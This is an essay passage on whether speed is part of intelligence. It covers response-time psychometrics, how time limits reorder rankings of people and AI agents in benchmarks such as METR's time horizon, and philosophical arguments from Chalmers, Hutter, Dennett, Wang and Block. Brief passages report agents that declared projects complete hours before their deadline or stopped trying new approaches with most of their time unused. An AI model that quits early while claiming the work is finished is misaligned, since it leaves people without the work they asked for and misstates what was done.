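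The test's design alone could have explained this. The problems became harder as the test went on, and the test ended after five wrong answers in a row, so the best solvers spent more of their time on hard problems. Schirner and colleagues therefore compared people on each problem separately. Higher scorers were faster on the first eight problems and slower on the other sixteen. Their faster answers on the early problems agree with Thorndike and colleagues, who wrote that people who can do harder things generally do the easier ones more quickly.

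The slower half is harder to interpret, because the analysis includes only correct answers. Some correct answers to the hardest problems must be lucky guesses, which are often quick and probably more common among low scorers. These guesses would make low scorers look faster at solving the problems than they are.

Gonthier's experiment avoids this difficulty because it timed all answers, right or wrong. Without a time limit, students with higher ability again spent longer on the difficult matrices. Under the 10-minute limit, this difference in time mostly disappeared, but the gap in accuracy between stronger and weaker students did not shrink significantly. So the extra time was probably not the main reason for the stronger students' advantage.

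Persistence may explain some of this. *Faster ≠ Smarter* found that children with higher ability take longer to give *incorrect* answers, especially when the task matches their ability. They seem to keep working on problems they have a reasonable chance of solving, while weaker children give up or guess.

### Estimating speed and ability separately

A person's average time per item is a poor measure of speed, because some items require more labour than others. In van der Linden's example, one person adds 375 and 229 in 9 seconds, while another adds 375, 229, 58 and 79 in 13 seconds. The second person takes longer but may well be working faster. Van der Linden therefore defines speed as the amount of labour an item requires divided by the time a person takes. If the longer sum requires twice as much labour, the second person works about 1.4 times as fast.

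With logarithms, the division becomes a subtraction:

$$\ln T = \beta - \tau + \varepsilon$$

Here *T* is the time a person takes on an item, β is the logarithm of the labour the item requires, τ is the logarithm of the person's speed, and ε is random variation. A second equation gives the probability of a correct answer from the person's ability and the item's difficulty. It is much like the formula for Thurstone's surface, but without the time term. Statisticians estimate the quantities in both equations from a set of test results, along with how speed and ability vary together among the test-takers.

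These estimates show no general relationship between speed and ability. Van der Linden reports a correlation of 0.30 for an American accounting examination, 0.04 for a military arithmetic test, −0.25 for the mathematics section of a business school admission test, and −0.65 for a test called the Natural World Assessment Test. On the last two, more able people tended to work more slowly. Van der Linden attributes these differences to able people managing their time better, speeding up when a limit is tight and slowing down when they have plenty of time. *Testing Replicability and Generalizability of the Time on Task Effect* also notes that the direction of the relationship differs between complex tasks.

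Speed in this model is the pace at which someone chose to work, which may be well below their fastest. Kyllonen and Zu describe how easily this pace changes. Several hundred military trainees took simple reaction tests, and after each response they were told either how fast they had been or whether they had been right. They took about 500 milliseconds and got 90 percent right with feedback on speed, compared with about 700 milliseconds and 98 percent with feedback on accuracy.

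The model's estimate of ability also depends on the chosen pace, and would have been higher if the same person had worked more slowly. De Boeck and Jeon (2019), in *An Overview of Models for Response Times and Processes in Cognitive Tests*, therefore call the estimates "effective" speed and ability. Tijmstra and Bolsinova (2018), in *On the Importance of the Speed-Ability Trade-Off*, conclude that a test always measures ability at a certain speed. People can lose accuracy at different rates as they speed up, so their ranking can change with the time limit, as the ranking of AI systems can change with the amount of computing they are allowed. A tester has to measure the same person at several speeds, as Lohman did with deadlines, to separate the person's limits from their choice of pace.

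For simple decisions, the diffusion model offers another way to separate the possible causes of a slow response. It assumes that evidence for each of two answers builds up with random fluctuations until it reaches a threshold, and the person then responds. Someone may be slow because the evidence builds up slowly, because the threshold is high, or because seeing the question and pressing the button take a long time. Roger Ratcliff and colleagues used the model to study why older adults were slower than younger ones at deciding whether strings of letters were words. The older adults had higher thresholds and took longer to see the letters and press the button, but evidence built up just as fast for them as for the younger adults.

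### A cause or only a correlate

Speed could plausibly cause better reasoning. A person solving a matrix has to keep several rules in working memory, the small store of information the mind is currently using. The rules fade, so a faster thinker might combine them before losing any. *Scoring Alternatives for Mental Speed Tests* contrasts this kind of account with theories that treat working memory capacity itself as the main basis of reasoning. The two are compatible, since speed could also increase that capacity.

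Correlations can't show whether greater speed improves reasoning, because something else, such as steady attention or a healthy brain, might improve both. To find out, researchers have to make people faster and see whether they reason better. Anna-Lena Schubert and colleagues tried this with nicotine in their 2018 paper *Faster, but not smarter*. Compared with a placebo, nicotine sped up some mental processing but didn't raise intelligence test scores. Schirner and colleagues cite similar evidence that training can make people faster at the tasks they practise but doesn't improve their performance on other measures.

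These results count against the idea that any gain in speed improves reasoning, but they don't rule out a slower effect. A child who thinks faster might learn more every year, and a drug that makes someone slightly faster for an afternoon can't show what a lifetime of faster thinking would do.

Most of the evidence suggests that speed correlates with ability in people, but that neither determines the other. John Carroll reanalysed 461 sets of test results collected between 1925 and 1987, and found eight broad abilities below general intelligence. Three of them were kinds of speed, but Carroll concluded that general intelligence is mainly a matter of level, meaning how difficult a problem a person can solve. In a much smaller study of 52 high-ability students, Lajoie and Shore found that speed did not improve the prediction of IQ once they had accounted for accuracy.

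Speed does affect a timed score, though, and how much depends on the time limit. In an experiment by Kyllonen and two colleagues, people memorised pairs of common words and later had to recall or recognise one word of each pair. Those with larger vocabularies remembered more. Speed at a separate, simple word task predicted how much people remembered when they had half a second to study each pair, but made no noticeable difference when they had longer.

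## How the choice of time limit changes the ranking

The choice of time limit can change which solver comes first. On Thurstone's surface, two people with equal scores at two minutes per task can have different scores at one minute or four. Two programs with equal scores at one time limit can differ far more at another.

Suppose two programs search for the answers to checkable problems, each testing a million candidates a second. Program A starts searching at once. Program B first spends half an hour analysing the problem, which rules out all but one in every 1,024 candidates, and then searches the rest. The table gives the longest answer, in bits, that each program is sure to find.

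| Time limit | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 25 | 0 |
| 10 minutes | 29 | 0 |
| 1 hour | 31 | 40 |
| 10 hours | 35 | 44 |

B overtakes A about two seconds after it starts searching. With a 20-minute limit, A would score 30 bits and B zero, so the tester couldn't distinguish B from a program that does nothing. With a 40-minute limit, B would score 39 bits and A 31.

### Experts against AI agents

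In 2024, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published RE-Bench, which compared human experts with AI agents (language models that can run code and use other tools) on open-ended research engineering. The agents led when everyone had two hours, but the experts gained more from extra time and overtook them at longer time limits.

The best models have since become much better at this kind of work. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave eight AI research tasks to 24 experts and 20 models. Each run could last up to 120 hours and use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100, a chip widely used for AI. The expert or model designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent did the programming for everyone.

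Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much chip time a model and the best expert attempt each needed to reach the same score. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model, was 2.3 times as efficient as the expert, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. At that ratio, a score that took the expert 40 hours would take the model about 17. The expert matched the final score of OpenAI's o1, from 2024, with about 7 percent of the model's budget, or less than three hours.

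Newer models are also more likely to keep improving their results late in a run. After 30 hours of chip time, 43 percent of Claude Fable 5.1's runs still improved their result, compared with 21 percent of GPT-5's. Nobody had more than 40 hours, so the experts might still overtake the models on a longer project. The strongest experts measured how much results varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that, whereas Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check that an improvement was real. Mistaking chance variation for improvement could lead to errors that add up over several months.

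*TasteVal* also shows that the two versions of the timed definition can give very different measures of the same progress. The chip time needed to reach a given score has halved about every 3 months since December 2025, while the score reached with the full budget has doubled about every 14.6 months. For example, if an expert scores 0.95 after 20 hours and 1.00 after 40, a model that scores about 5 percent higher throughout will reach 1.00 after 20 hours. It is then twice as efficient as the expert, but only 5 percent ahead at the end.

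### Crossings between AI systems

*Infrathon* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) asked six models to improve the software that trains and runs AI systems, in 25 tasks with a limit of 12 or 24 hours each. A quarter of the way through the time limit, GPT-6 Astra led with an average rank score of 84.0, against 79.2 for Claude Opus 5.5. Halfway through, Claude led by 89.6 to 80.0, and it stayed ahead.

In 51 of the 150 runs, the model set a new best score after at least a quarter of the budget had passed without improvement, so extending the flat curve would have given the wrong forecast. Qwen 3.8 Flash's score on one task stayed at 6.05 for nearly seven hours and then rose to 8.58.

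Some rankings reverse, as in the invented case, because one method spends time on preparation. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) compares two ways for GPT-5.4 to write a program that plays a dungeon game. In the first, the model only revises its program. In the second, it also spends part of its time improving its harness, the software that gives it tools and manages its work. The first method led 9.3 points to 8.3 after two hours, but trailed 9.6 to 11.8 after four hours and 9.9 to 13.3 after twelve.

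More time can also change which tasks a solver seems to be good at. *AutoDataBench* (2026) tests whether agents can write useful training data, normally within 45 minutes. With that limit, the model Kimi K3 scored 0.31, 0.06 and 0.18 on three groups of tasks. With 180 minutes it scored 0.56, 0.44 and 0.62, so its score on the third group went from well below its score on the first to above it.

### Hours, tokens, money and experiments

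A tester can set the budget in clock time, computing steps, tokens, money or experiments, and the choice may change which model wins. *TasteVal* limits the chip time that experiments use. Thinking between experiments doesn't count against that budget and is limited only by the 120-hour limit.

Jaffe and Sherburn also report that an average run cost $282 in total with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert, whose salary they counted at $119 an hour. The 40 hours of chip time cost at most $100, at $2.50 an hour. For the price of one expert run, a tester could buy about 32 runs of the model and keep the best, so the model's lead would probably be larger if the budget were set in dollars.

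Clock time depends on details that have little to do with the solver's method. METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete. But it doesn't publish exact times, because they vary greatly with the setup and the company running the model.

Counting actions or tokens also has problems. On one of the *Infrathon* tasks, GLM 5.3 Flash took 1,715 actions and Qwen took 884, yet Qwen's program ran two and a half times as fast. A limit of 900 actions would have stopped GLM about halfway and let Qwen finish. Hu and colleagues could count only the tokens that the models displayed, not their hidden reasoning.

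Whether the limit is set in seconds or steps matters most when a solver can run copies of itself. If one attempt at a checkable problem succeeds 20 percent of the time, ten independent attempts produce at least one success 89 percent of the time. Ten copies working at once take no longer than one, but they use ten times as many steps. A tester who limits only seconds is therefore partly measuring how many machines the solver has.

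Running copies of a model in parallel saves little time when each step depends on the result of the one before. To measure this, Hu and colleagues compared one long run with the best of four runs a quarter as long, using Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on six tasks. The four short runs used the same total chip time as the long run, but on separate machines they would finish in a quarter of the clock time. The best short run reached 103 percent of the long run's score on tasks about a single computation, but only 77 percent on tasks about a complete system.

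Claude did better with short runs on three of the six tasks, while Astra did better with one long run on all six. So how a tester divides a fixed budget can change the ranking.

### Reasoning settings

Many language models have a setting that controls how much they reason before they act. *Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench* (2026) ran one model at five settings on 50 circuit design tasks. Depending on the setting, the model solved between 8 and 72 percent of the tasks in two hours, and between 8 and 82 percent in six. It solved more tasks with the additional four hours only at the two highest settings. At the lowest setting, every run that failed had made its last change to the circuit within the first hour.

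The setting therefore acts as a second limit, which a tester should report with the score. Measuring in a unit that doesn't count reasoning can hide the cost of doing more of it. Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. Its efficiency in chip time rose by a factor of 1.38, but the interval, 0.86 to 2.18, includes 1, which would mean no improvement. The total cost rose by 53 percent, so the extra thinking may not have been worth the money.

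Agents also often stop early, as some people do with hard problems. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes agents that could check their remaining tokens, computing and time at any moment but left most of each unused. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline. Another ruled out six approaches within 14 hours and then never changed its approach again, although 110 hours remained.

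In *Infrathon*, a program told models to continue whenever they tried to finish early. After one such prompt, GLM raised its score on a task by 24.8 percent. A tester who wants to know what a model can do in 24 hours has reason to use these prompts. A test without them would measure what the model does unprompted, which may matter more to someone who plans to run it unsupervised.

### METR's time horizon

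METR's *time horizon* is a measure of task difficulty. An AI's 50 percent time horizon is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that METR predicts the AI will succeed at half the time. People often mistake it for a time limit, or for how long an AI can work without help, but an AI with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in 20 minutes.

METR first estimates how long each task takes a person, usually by paying skilled professionals to do it and averaging the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent. The agent has a limit on tokens and time during each run, but readers can't tell from the horizon what that limit was.

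The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR excludes long tasks that split easily into short ones. For example, solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems counts as doing a one-hour task a thousand times, because a thousand people could share the work.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task the best models can complete has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

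The exact lengths are uncertain because few people have done the longest tasks under test conditions. In an earlier version of the suite, METR (2026) measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours on that earlier version, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Faisal says human times in the new suite are also mostly estimates.

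The time horizon, like an ability score in C-test ONE, is the difficulty at which a solver with limited resources succeeds half the time. But METR's scale depends on which people did the tasks, while *Kt* does not.

The people whose times set METR's scale play a role similar to the reference machine in C-test ONE. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that different ways of handling the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent. However, a consistent error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3, so the trend is more reliable than any particular horizon.

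Doubling a time horizon may not be equally hard at every point on the scale, either. METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises by the same amount each time the human time doubles. Fithian (2026) tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Difficulty hardly changed between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, so raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

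A single horizon also leaves out how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) discusses results in which people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. If their chance of failure per hour had been constant, they would have succeeded about 6 percent of the time on 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded more than 20 percent of the time. An AI whose success rate falls faster could have the same 50 percent horizon as a person and still do worse on long tasks.

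### Reporting more than one budget

A tester can publish the score at every time limit and let readers choose the one they need. This gives up the single ranking, because neither solver is better overall when their score curves cross. It also costs more, especially when testing people. At $9,123 a run, 24 expert runs at one time limit cost about $219,000.

To save money, Hu and colleagues took the scores for shorter time limits from the same long runs, using each model's best result within each limit. But a solver with a 24-hour deadline may plan its first six hours differently from one that has only six, just as Gonthier's students worked differently when they knew about a limit. A well-designed version of program B would skip its analysis under a 20-minute limit and match program A. A curve from one long run can therefore understate what a solver would achieve with less time.

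Averaging the scores over several time limits gives a single ranking, but which program ranks first can depend on the weights. With equal weight on the four limits in the table, program A beats program B by 30 bits to 21. With equal weight on every minute up to ten hours, B wins by about 41 to 33. The anytime test, which weights short and long slots equally, is also an average of this kind. Dividing success by time, as Achille and Soatto suggest, still requires choosing a limit, because the result depends on when the tester ends the test.

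Some tasks have a natural deadline. A forecast of tomorrow's weather has to be ready today, and a chess player has to move before the clock runs out. Using that deadline as the time limit is easy to justify, and the score predicts how useful the solver would be for that task. But natural deadlines don't give a single score for general intelligence, since a solver may do well at tasks with short deadlines and badly at those with long ones. Many problems, such as proving a theorem, have no natural deadline.

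A tester could instead give an AI as much time as a human expert needs for each task, using completion times like those METR measured. The limits would then suit both short and long tasks. But they would depend on which experts the tester hired, and the AI's score would again be partly a comparison with people.

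## Whether speed is part of intelligence or only of performance

Moving a program to a chip a thousand times as fast leaves its code and stored knowledge unchanged but raises its score on a test timed in seconds, by about ten bits if the program works by universal search. If the score measures intelligence, the new chip has made the program more intelligent. Many people find that absurd and conclude that a timed test can measure only performance.

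The dispute mixes three claims that need separate answers:

- A measure of intelligence has to limit the number of steps a solver may take.
- The limit should be in seconds, so that the speed of the solver's hardware counts.
- A faster chip makes the same program more intelligent.

Someone can accept any of these claims without accepting the ones below it, and most arguments about speed support only one or two of them.

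### What a slow machine could do in the end

Hall sets speed aside in asking whether a mind can keep learning without limit, because a slow universal machine can eventually compute whatever a fast one can. Hall concludes that humanity can keep learning this way, at least when people work together as a scientific community. Future machines may be faster and have more memory, but on this view they will "differ quantitatively and not qualitatively" from us.

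The essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* rejects arguments that assume unlimited time or memory, because no real mind has either. An ant with billions of years and galaxies full of notebooks could perhaps understand human civilisation, but no such ant will exist, and most of the understanding would be in the notebooks. Similarly, a person imitating a computer with pencil and paper at one step a second would need about 114,000 years to repeat what a machine running a billion steps a second does in an hour.

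The argument from universality also implies that method doesn't matter. If speed is irrelevant because a slower machine eventually finds the answer, then method is irrelevant too, since blind search eventually solves every checkable problem that has an answer. Ranking an expert above blind search requires a limit on the number of steps. So Hall's argument, which concerns what a mind could ever learn, is no objection to a time limit in a measure of problem solving.

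Hall's program that takes a college course in ten minutes makes a better case for counting speed. Hall adds that it could read a book in one second, write one in two or three hours and produce a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks. (The reading time is too optimistic. A book that takes a person six hours would take this program about 22 seconds.)

Such a program would be more useful than a person, but so would a thousand ordinary writers, and nobody would call any of those writers more intelligent for it. Hall's examples are stronger evidence when the work can't be divided, as in a long proof where each step depends on the one before.

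### The same mind at a different speed

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), separates speed from intelligence by comparing two kinds of runaway progress in AI. In a *speed explosion*, AI systems design faster chips for themselves to run on. If speed doubles after every two years of the designers' own working time, the first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, and the next takes six months. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years if physics allowed it. In an *intelligence explosion*, each generation designs a more intelligent successor. Either could happen without the other. For example, the chip designers might think faster and faster without ever having an idea that the first generation couldn't have had.

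The comparison shows that the two ideas are different, but not that speed adds nothing to intelligence. Chalmers assumes that speed adds nothing without arguing for it. This assumption fits awkwardly with another in the same paper, that we can measure intelligence wholly by behaviour. Two systems that give the same reply, one after a second and the other after a year, behave alike only if we ignore the timing.

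Hutter's measure of universal intelligence ignores running time, but he takes up the question of speed in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). He considers a virtual world in which the inhabitants and their surroundings all run on one computer. If the computer becomes a thousand times as fast, the inhabitants notice nothing, because their thoughts and clocks speed up together. If they can see our world, people here seem to them "slower (but not dumber)".

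An inhabitant who needed an hour for a problem before the change still needs an hour by the local clock and the same number of steps, but an observer outside sees the answer after 3.6 seconds. A score based on steps stays the same, while a score based on seconds depends on which clock the tester uses. The example is a good reason not to treat seconds as an absolute unit of intelligence, but not a reason to drop the limit on steps.

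The result is different if only the solver speeds up. It can think more about each observation before the next one arrives, and Hutter expects its decisions to improve, up to a limit set by the information it has. If only the surroundings speed up, the solver gets more information for each decision but has less time to use it. Speed relative to the surroundings can therefore affect how good a decision is, as well as how soon the solver makes it.

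How much speed helps depends on the task and the method. A perfect tic-tac-toe player can't improve with a faster chip, because no strategy beats the one it already has. Perfect chess exists in theory, but searching the whole game would take far too long on any computer we could build, so a chess program can still improve with a faster chip. Some programs use extra computation well, while others stop improving however much they get.

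Hutter then considers two programs that always give the same outputs, where one is faster. If faster hardware doesn't add intelligence, perhaps faster software doesn't either. Hutter leaves the question open, concluding only that the boundary between speed and intelligence is "non-trivial" to draw.

A limit on steps is a reasonable way to separate speed that is part of intelligence from speed that is only part of performance. A faster chip runs a program in the same number of steps, whereas a better algorithm takes fewer. If better algorithms didn't count, the timed definition couldn't credit a solver for avoiding a search, which is most of what it is supposed to measure.

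### Deadlines that the world sets

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in *Fast Thinking* (1987) that speed is "of the essence" for intelligence, because a creature that can't work out what is happening around it in time to protect itself isn't practically intelligent, however complex it is. The speed that matters is relative to events. If everything important in the universe happened a hundred times more slowly, a mind could also run a hundred times more slowly and lose nothing, though the same mind would be helpless in our universe.

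Dennett imagines the same program running on two machines, one of them a million times slower and perhaps made of beer cans and string. Both compute the same function, but only the fast machine can guide a body through the world. A decision that takes the fast machine one second would take the slow one more than 11 days, which is too late to avoid an approaching car.

This supports a limit in seconds, at least for a solver that has to deal with events it doesn't control, but it doesn't support rewarding speed indefinitely. Once a solver reacts in time to everything that matters, more speed gives it the kind of advantage Dennett describes only if it uses the spare time to make better decisions. Dennett also allows that AI researchers could discover how minds work even if their programs ran too slowly to control anything. For that purpose, a slow program would be as good an explanation as a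 fast one.

Pei Wang, an AI researcher, makes limited time part of the definition of intelligence. Wang's *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". An intelligent system has limited hardware and must remain open to new information and new tasks that arrive at any time with their own deadlines. Wang's *Intelligence under restriction* contrasts this with an ordinary algorithm that solves a problem in three seconds. The algorithm has no answer after two seconds, and its answer doesn't improve if the user can wait another four seconds. An intelligent system, in Wang's sense, would have to adjust its work to the time available.

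Legg and Hutter kept resource limits out of their definition of intelligence. Wang replies that systems with limited resources have fundamentally different properties from systems with unlimited resources, and don't necessarily become more like them as their resources grow. A theory that leaves out the limits may therefore describe a different kind of system. Wang's reply is convincing for problem solving, because the best policy without limits can be an exhaustive search that would be useless with them.

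Wang presents the definition as a working definition, which researchers choose for a purpose and judge by whether it is close to ordinary usage, exact, fruitful and simple. Much of the dispute about speed is about which definition to choose by these criteria. A limit on steps is fruitful because without one the score can't distinguish an expert from blind search on solvable, checkable problems. Ordinary usage is less decisive, since we call clever people "quick" but also admire a thinker who takes years to get something right.

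Wang's definition gives little support to the idea that a faster chip adds intelligence. Suppose brute force takes ten hours on a problem and the deadline is one hour. The solver has to find a better method or settle for a rough answer. On a chip a thousand times as fast, brute force takes 36 seconds. In Wang's terms, the system now has sufficient resources, so ordinary computation is enough and the problem no longer requires intelligence.

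Soatto approaches deadlines by listing behaviour that no intelligent system should show, such as failing to adapt to the speed of the environment, spending as much effort on a trivial task as on a complex one, and starting a task that will take longer than the lifetime of the universe. A zebra at a pond illustrates the difficulty of deadlines, because it doesn't know how long it has before a predator sees it. If it stays too long, a predator eats it, and if it always runs at once, it dies of thirst.

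The zebra needs good judgement about when to stop drinking, which faster legs or nerves wouldn't provide. Wang's requirement is also largely about using the available time well. A slow solver can be better at this than a fast one, so a test with unpredictable deadlines would measure something that a test with one fixed limit mostly misses.

### Slow thinkers and quality

The most natural objection to a time limit is that it misses slow thinkers who eventually solve problems that faster people never do. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's last theorem for about seven years, and no hour-long test could have shown that he would prove it. Hall says that people like Newton and Einstein are generally thought to have seen things that ordinary people couldn't, "no matter how long they took". Hall also wonders whether a sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 would just get a lot of work done, while one with an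 IQ of 140 or 200 would improve itself at an accelerating rate.

Nobody can test the claim about Newton, since no ordinary person has had a thousand years to work on gravity. But a simple example shows how a slow solver can have the greater ability. Suppose a fast program takes a billion steps a second and needs 2ⁿ steps for a problem of size *n*, while a slow program takes one step a second but needs only *n*² steps. When *n* is large enough, the slow program finishes first.

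| Problem size *n* | Fast program | Slow program |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.001 seconds | 7 minutes |
| 30 | 1 second | 15 minutes |
| 40 | 18 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 50 | 13 days | 42 minutes |
| 60 | 37 years | 1 hour |

With one minute per problem, the fast program solves problems up to size 35 and the slow one up to size 7. With an hour, the fast program reaches 41 and the slow one 60. A chip a thousand times as fast would bring the fast program only to 51 in that hour. The case of the slow thinker is therefore an objection to short time limits, and a tester can answer it by allowing more time. Removing the limit would hide the slow program's advantage, because both programs would then solve everything.

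Psychologists can sensibly ask how hard a problem someone can solve with no time limit, because people often stop making progress after a while. But this question doesn't distinguish between programs that can search forever.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* makes a similar distinction for machines. According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 5*, a *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind does, only much faster. A *quality superintelligence* can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, though it may be no faster or better at what they can do. Bostrom compares the difference in quality to the one between people and other animals. Hutter similarly writes that humans are "not faster but more intelligent than dogs".

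Bostrom adds that each kind of superintelligence could eventually lead to the other. A fast human-level mind, for example, might spend a thousand years of its own time designing a better mind. So the two kinds differ in what they can do directly, but perhaps not in what they could achieve indirectly.

The definition of quality needs the words "in practice" because a person with endless time and paper could carry out every step of the quality superintelligence's program and arrive at the same answers. Without a limit on steps, the difference in quality disappears along with the difference in speed. Someone who says intelligence depends on quality and not speed therefore still needs a limit on steps to define quality.

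Comparing solvers across problem sizes, as in the table, may distinguish the two. If two solvers use the same method and one runs ten times as fast, it will be ten times as fast on problems of every size. If they use different methods, the ratio of their speeds usually changes with difficulty. The fast program above is about 380,000 times as fast as the slow one at size 20, but at size 60 the slow program is about 320,000 times as fast as the other.

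The comparison isn't conclusive, because removing wasted steps from a program can also speed it up by a fixed factor of ten. From outside, this improvement looks the same as a faster chip, though a tester who can count steps can tell them apart.

### A machine that looks up its answers

A solver can also save time by storing its answers in advance. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) describes such a machine for the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Programmers store every conversation that could be typed in an hour and in which the machine's replies make sense. After each message from the judge, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and types the next line. Block thinks the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster" because its programmers did all the thinking.

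Block estimates that a list covering an hour of conversation would require about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries. But if the list is in alphabetical order, a computer that can jump to any entry in one step needs only about 5,000 comparisons to find the right place, so it would stay within almost any limit on steps.

No such memorising machine could fit in our universe, and Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist, uses this to defend the Turing test. According to his summary of the argument, *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), physical limits on storage and communication would prevent the machine from passing a test longer than a few seconds. Block had already answered this kind of objection by saying that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies. His answer is fair as an argument about the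 definition, but it needn't worry someone who tests actual solvers.

Aaronson uses a similar table to argue that nobody can show computers are unable to pass the Turing test unless they discuss resources. If a conversation never exceeds, say, 10²⁰ bits, a finite table can hold a suitable reply to everything. The relevant resources include memory and program length as well as time, and the table needs storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation.

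Aaronson also describes how other writers use the table's size to defend the idea that a machine could think. They argue that a program small enough to exist can't store all its replies, so it must produce them with something like concepts, learning and reasoning. Aaronson finds this extremely interesting but is reluctant to conclude that a compact program would have a mind and the table would not. A measure of problem solving only has to stop a solver from getting a high score for storage alone, so it doesn't depend on whether either one has a mind.

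Block anticipated that AI researchers would add a condition of this kind, and argued that it leads to a dilemma. If an intelligent system only has to postpone exponential growth in the resources it needs for long enough, some version of the table might qualify. If it has to avoid exponential growth altogether, people might not qualify, since our brains may only postpone it too.

The dilemma is serious for a definition that sorts systems into intelligent and unintelligent, which is the kind Block is discussing, but it does little harm to a score. A table with a quadrillion bits of memory can hold a yes-or-no answer to every 49-bit problem. Each further bit of problem length doubles the size of the table, so a thousand times as much memory adds only about ten bits, the same gain that blind search gets from a thousand times as much speed. Under a fixed limit on memory, the table gets a modest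 score, and the tester doesn't have to decide whether it thinks.

### Which memory needs a limit

A limit on steps already limits how much memory a solver can fill during the test. If each step writes to one cell, a solver that takes a trillion steps can fill at most a trillion cells. But the limit doesn't restrict what the solver stored before the test, which is when Block's machine stores all its answers.

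Whether the tester needs a separate limit on stored information depends on how the machine reaches its memory. A Turing machine's head moves one cell per step, so within a trillion steps it can't reach cells more than a trillion away, and any part of a table stored beyond that distance would be useless. But a designer could build the table into the machine's list of rules, with a separate chain of rules for every possible question. The machine would then finish in about as many steps as it takes to read the question and write the answer. A tester can prevent this by running every solver as a program on the same universal machine, which stores the solver's rules on the tape too. On a computer that can jump to any address in a single step, the tester needs an explicit limit on stored information.

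If the time budget is set in seconds, physics limits the size of the lookup table a machine can use, but the limit is very generous. A signal can travel 150,000 kilometres and back in one second, and a solid ball with that radius would contain about 10⁵⁴ atoms. At one bit per atom, that is enough to store a yes-or-no answer to every 179-bit problem. The time limit alone therefore rules out Block's machine, but not any table that people could actually build.

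A strict limit on memory would also exclude legitimate methods. Suppose a solver has to find which of 60 numbers add up to a given total. It can work out all 2³⁰ sums that the first 30 numbers can make, about a billion, and store them in order. Then, for each sum of the other 30 numbers, it looks up the missing amount. At a million lookups a second, this stage takes 18 minutes. If the solver can store only about a thousand sums at a time, it has to repeat the stage about a million times, which takes about 36 years. Storing all the sums is a clever use of memory, and a good measure should reward it.

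Stored knowledge should be treated the same way. The lemmas an expert knows are also information from before the test, and excluding them would exclude most of what the expert has learned. The limit on stored information should therefore be large enough for plenty of knowledge but far too small for a table of answers. A complete definition needs this limit, but testers will rarely have to enforce it if the problems are long and new.

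### What a faster chip changes

Changes to a solver or its surroundings affect the score differently under the two kinds of time budget. In the table, a step budget is assumed to cover all the machines a solver uses, and the surroundings are assumed to set the deadlines in the last row.

| Change | Score with a budget in steps | Score with a budget in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| A faster chip | Same | Higher |
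| Code that needs fewer steps | Higher | Higher |
| More machines working in parallel | Same | Higher, if the work divides |
| A faster virtual world, timed by its own clock | Same | Same |
| Faster surroundings that shorten the deadlines | Same | Lower |

The case for limiting steps is strong, because any ranking of methods depends on such a limit. The case for limiting seconds depends more on the situation. Dennett's and Wang's arguments apply whenever circumstances impose a deadline, such as for a driver or a zebra. They have little force for a mathematician who can take as long as needed to prove a theorem, or for a researcher who wants to know which of two algorithms is better.

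Whether a faster chip makes a program more intelligent depends on what counts as the solver. If the solver is the program alone, the upgrade doesn't change it, and Chalmers's assumption is right. If the solver is the program together with its hardware, the upgrade lets it solve problems by deadlines it used to miss. Calling this an increase in intelligence is consistent with the timed definition, but none of the arguments for deadlines requires it. Those arguments show that a solver must be fast enough for its surroundings, and a solver that is fast enough could still be poor at solving problems.

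When we test a computer, we usually learn more by treating the program as the solver and reporting the chip separately, since the same program can run on another chip. Nobody knows how to run one person's way of thinking on another person's brain, so we have little choice but to treat the whole person as the solver. If someone's nerve cells worked twice as fast and everything else about them stayed the same, we would probably just call them cleverer.

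A difference in speed between a person and a program is hard to interpret, but looking at how their times change with difficulty can help. If the program is a hundred times as fast as the person on both easy and hard problems, faster hardware could explain its whole advantage. If it is ten times as fast on easy problems and ten thousand times as fast on hard ones, faster hardware alone is an unlikely explanation, and the program probably has a better method for the hard ones.
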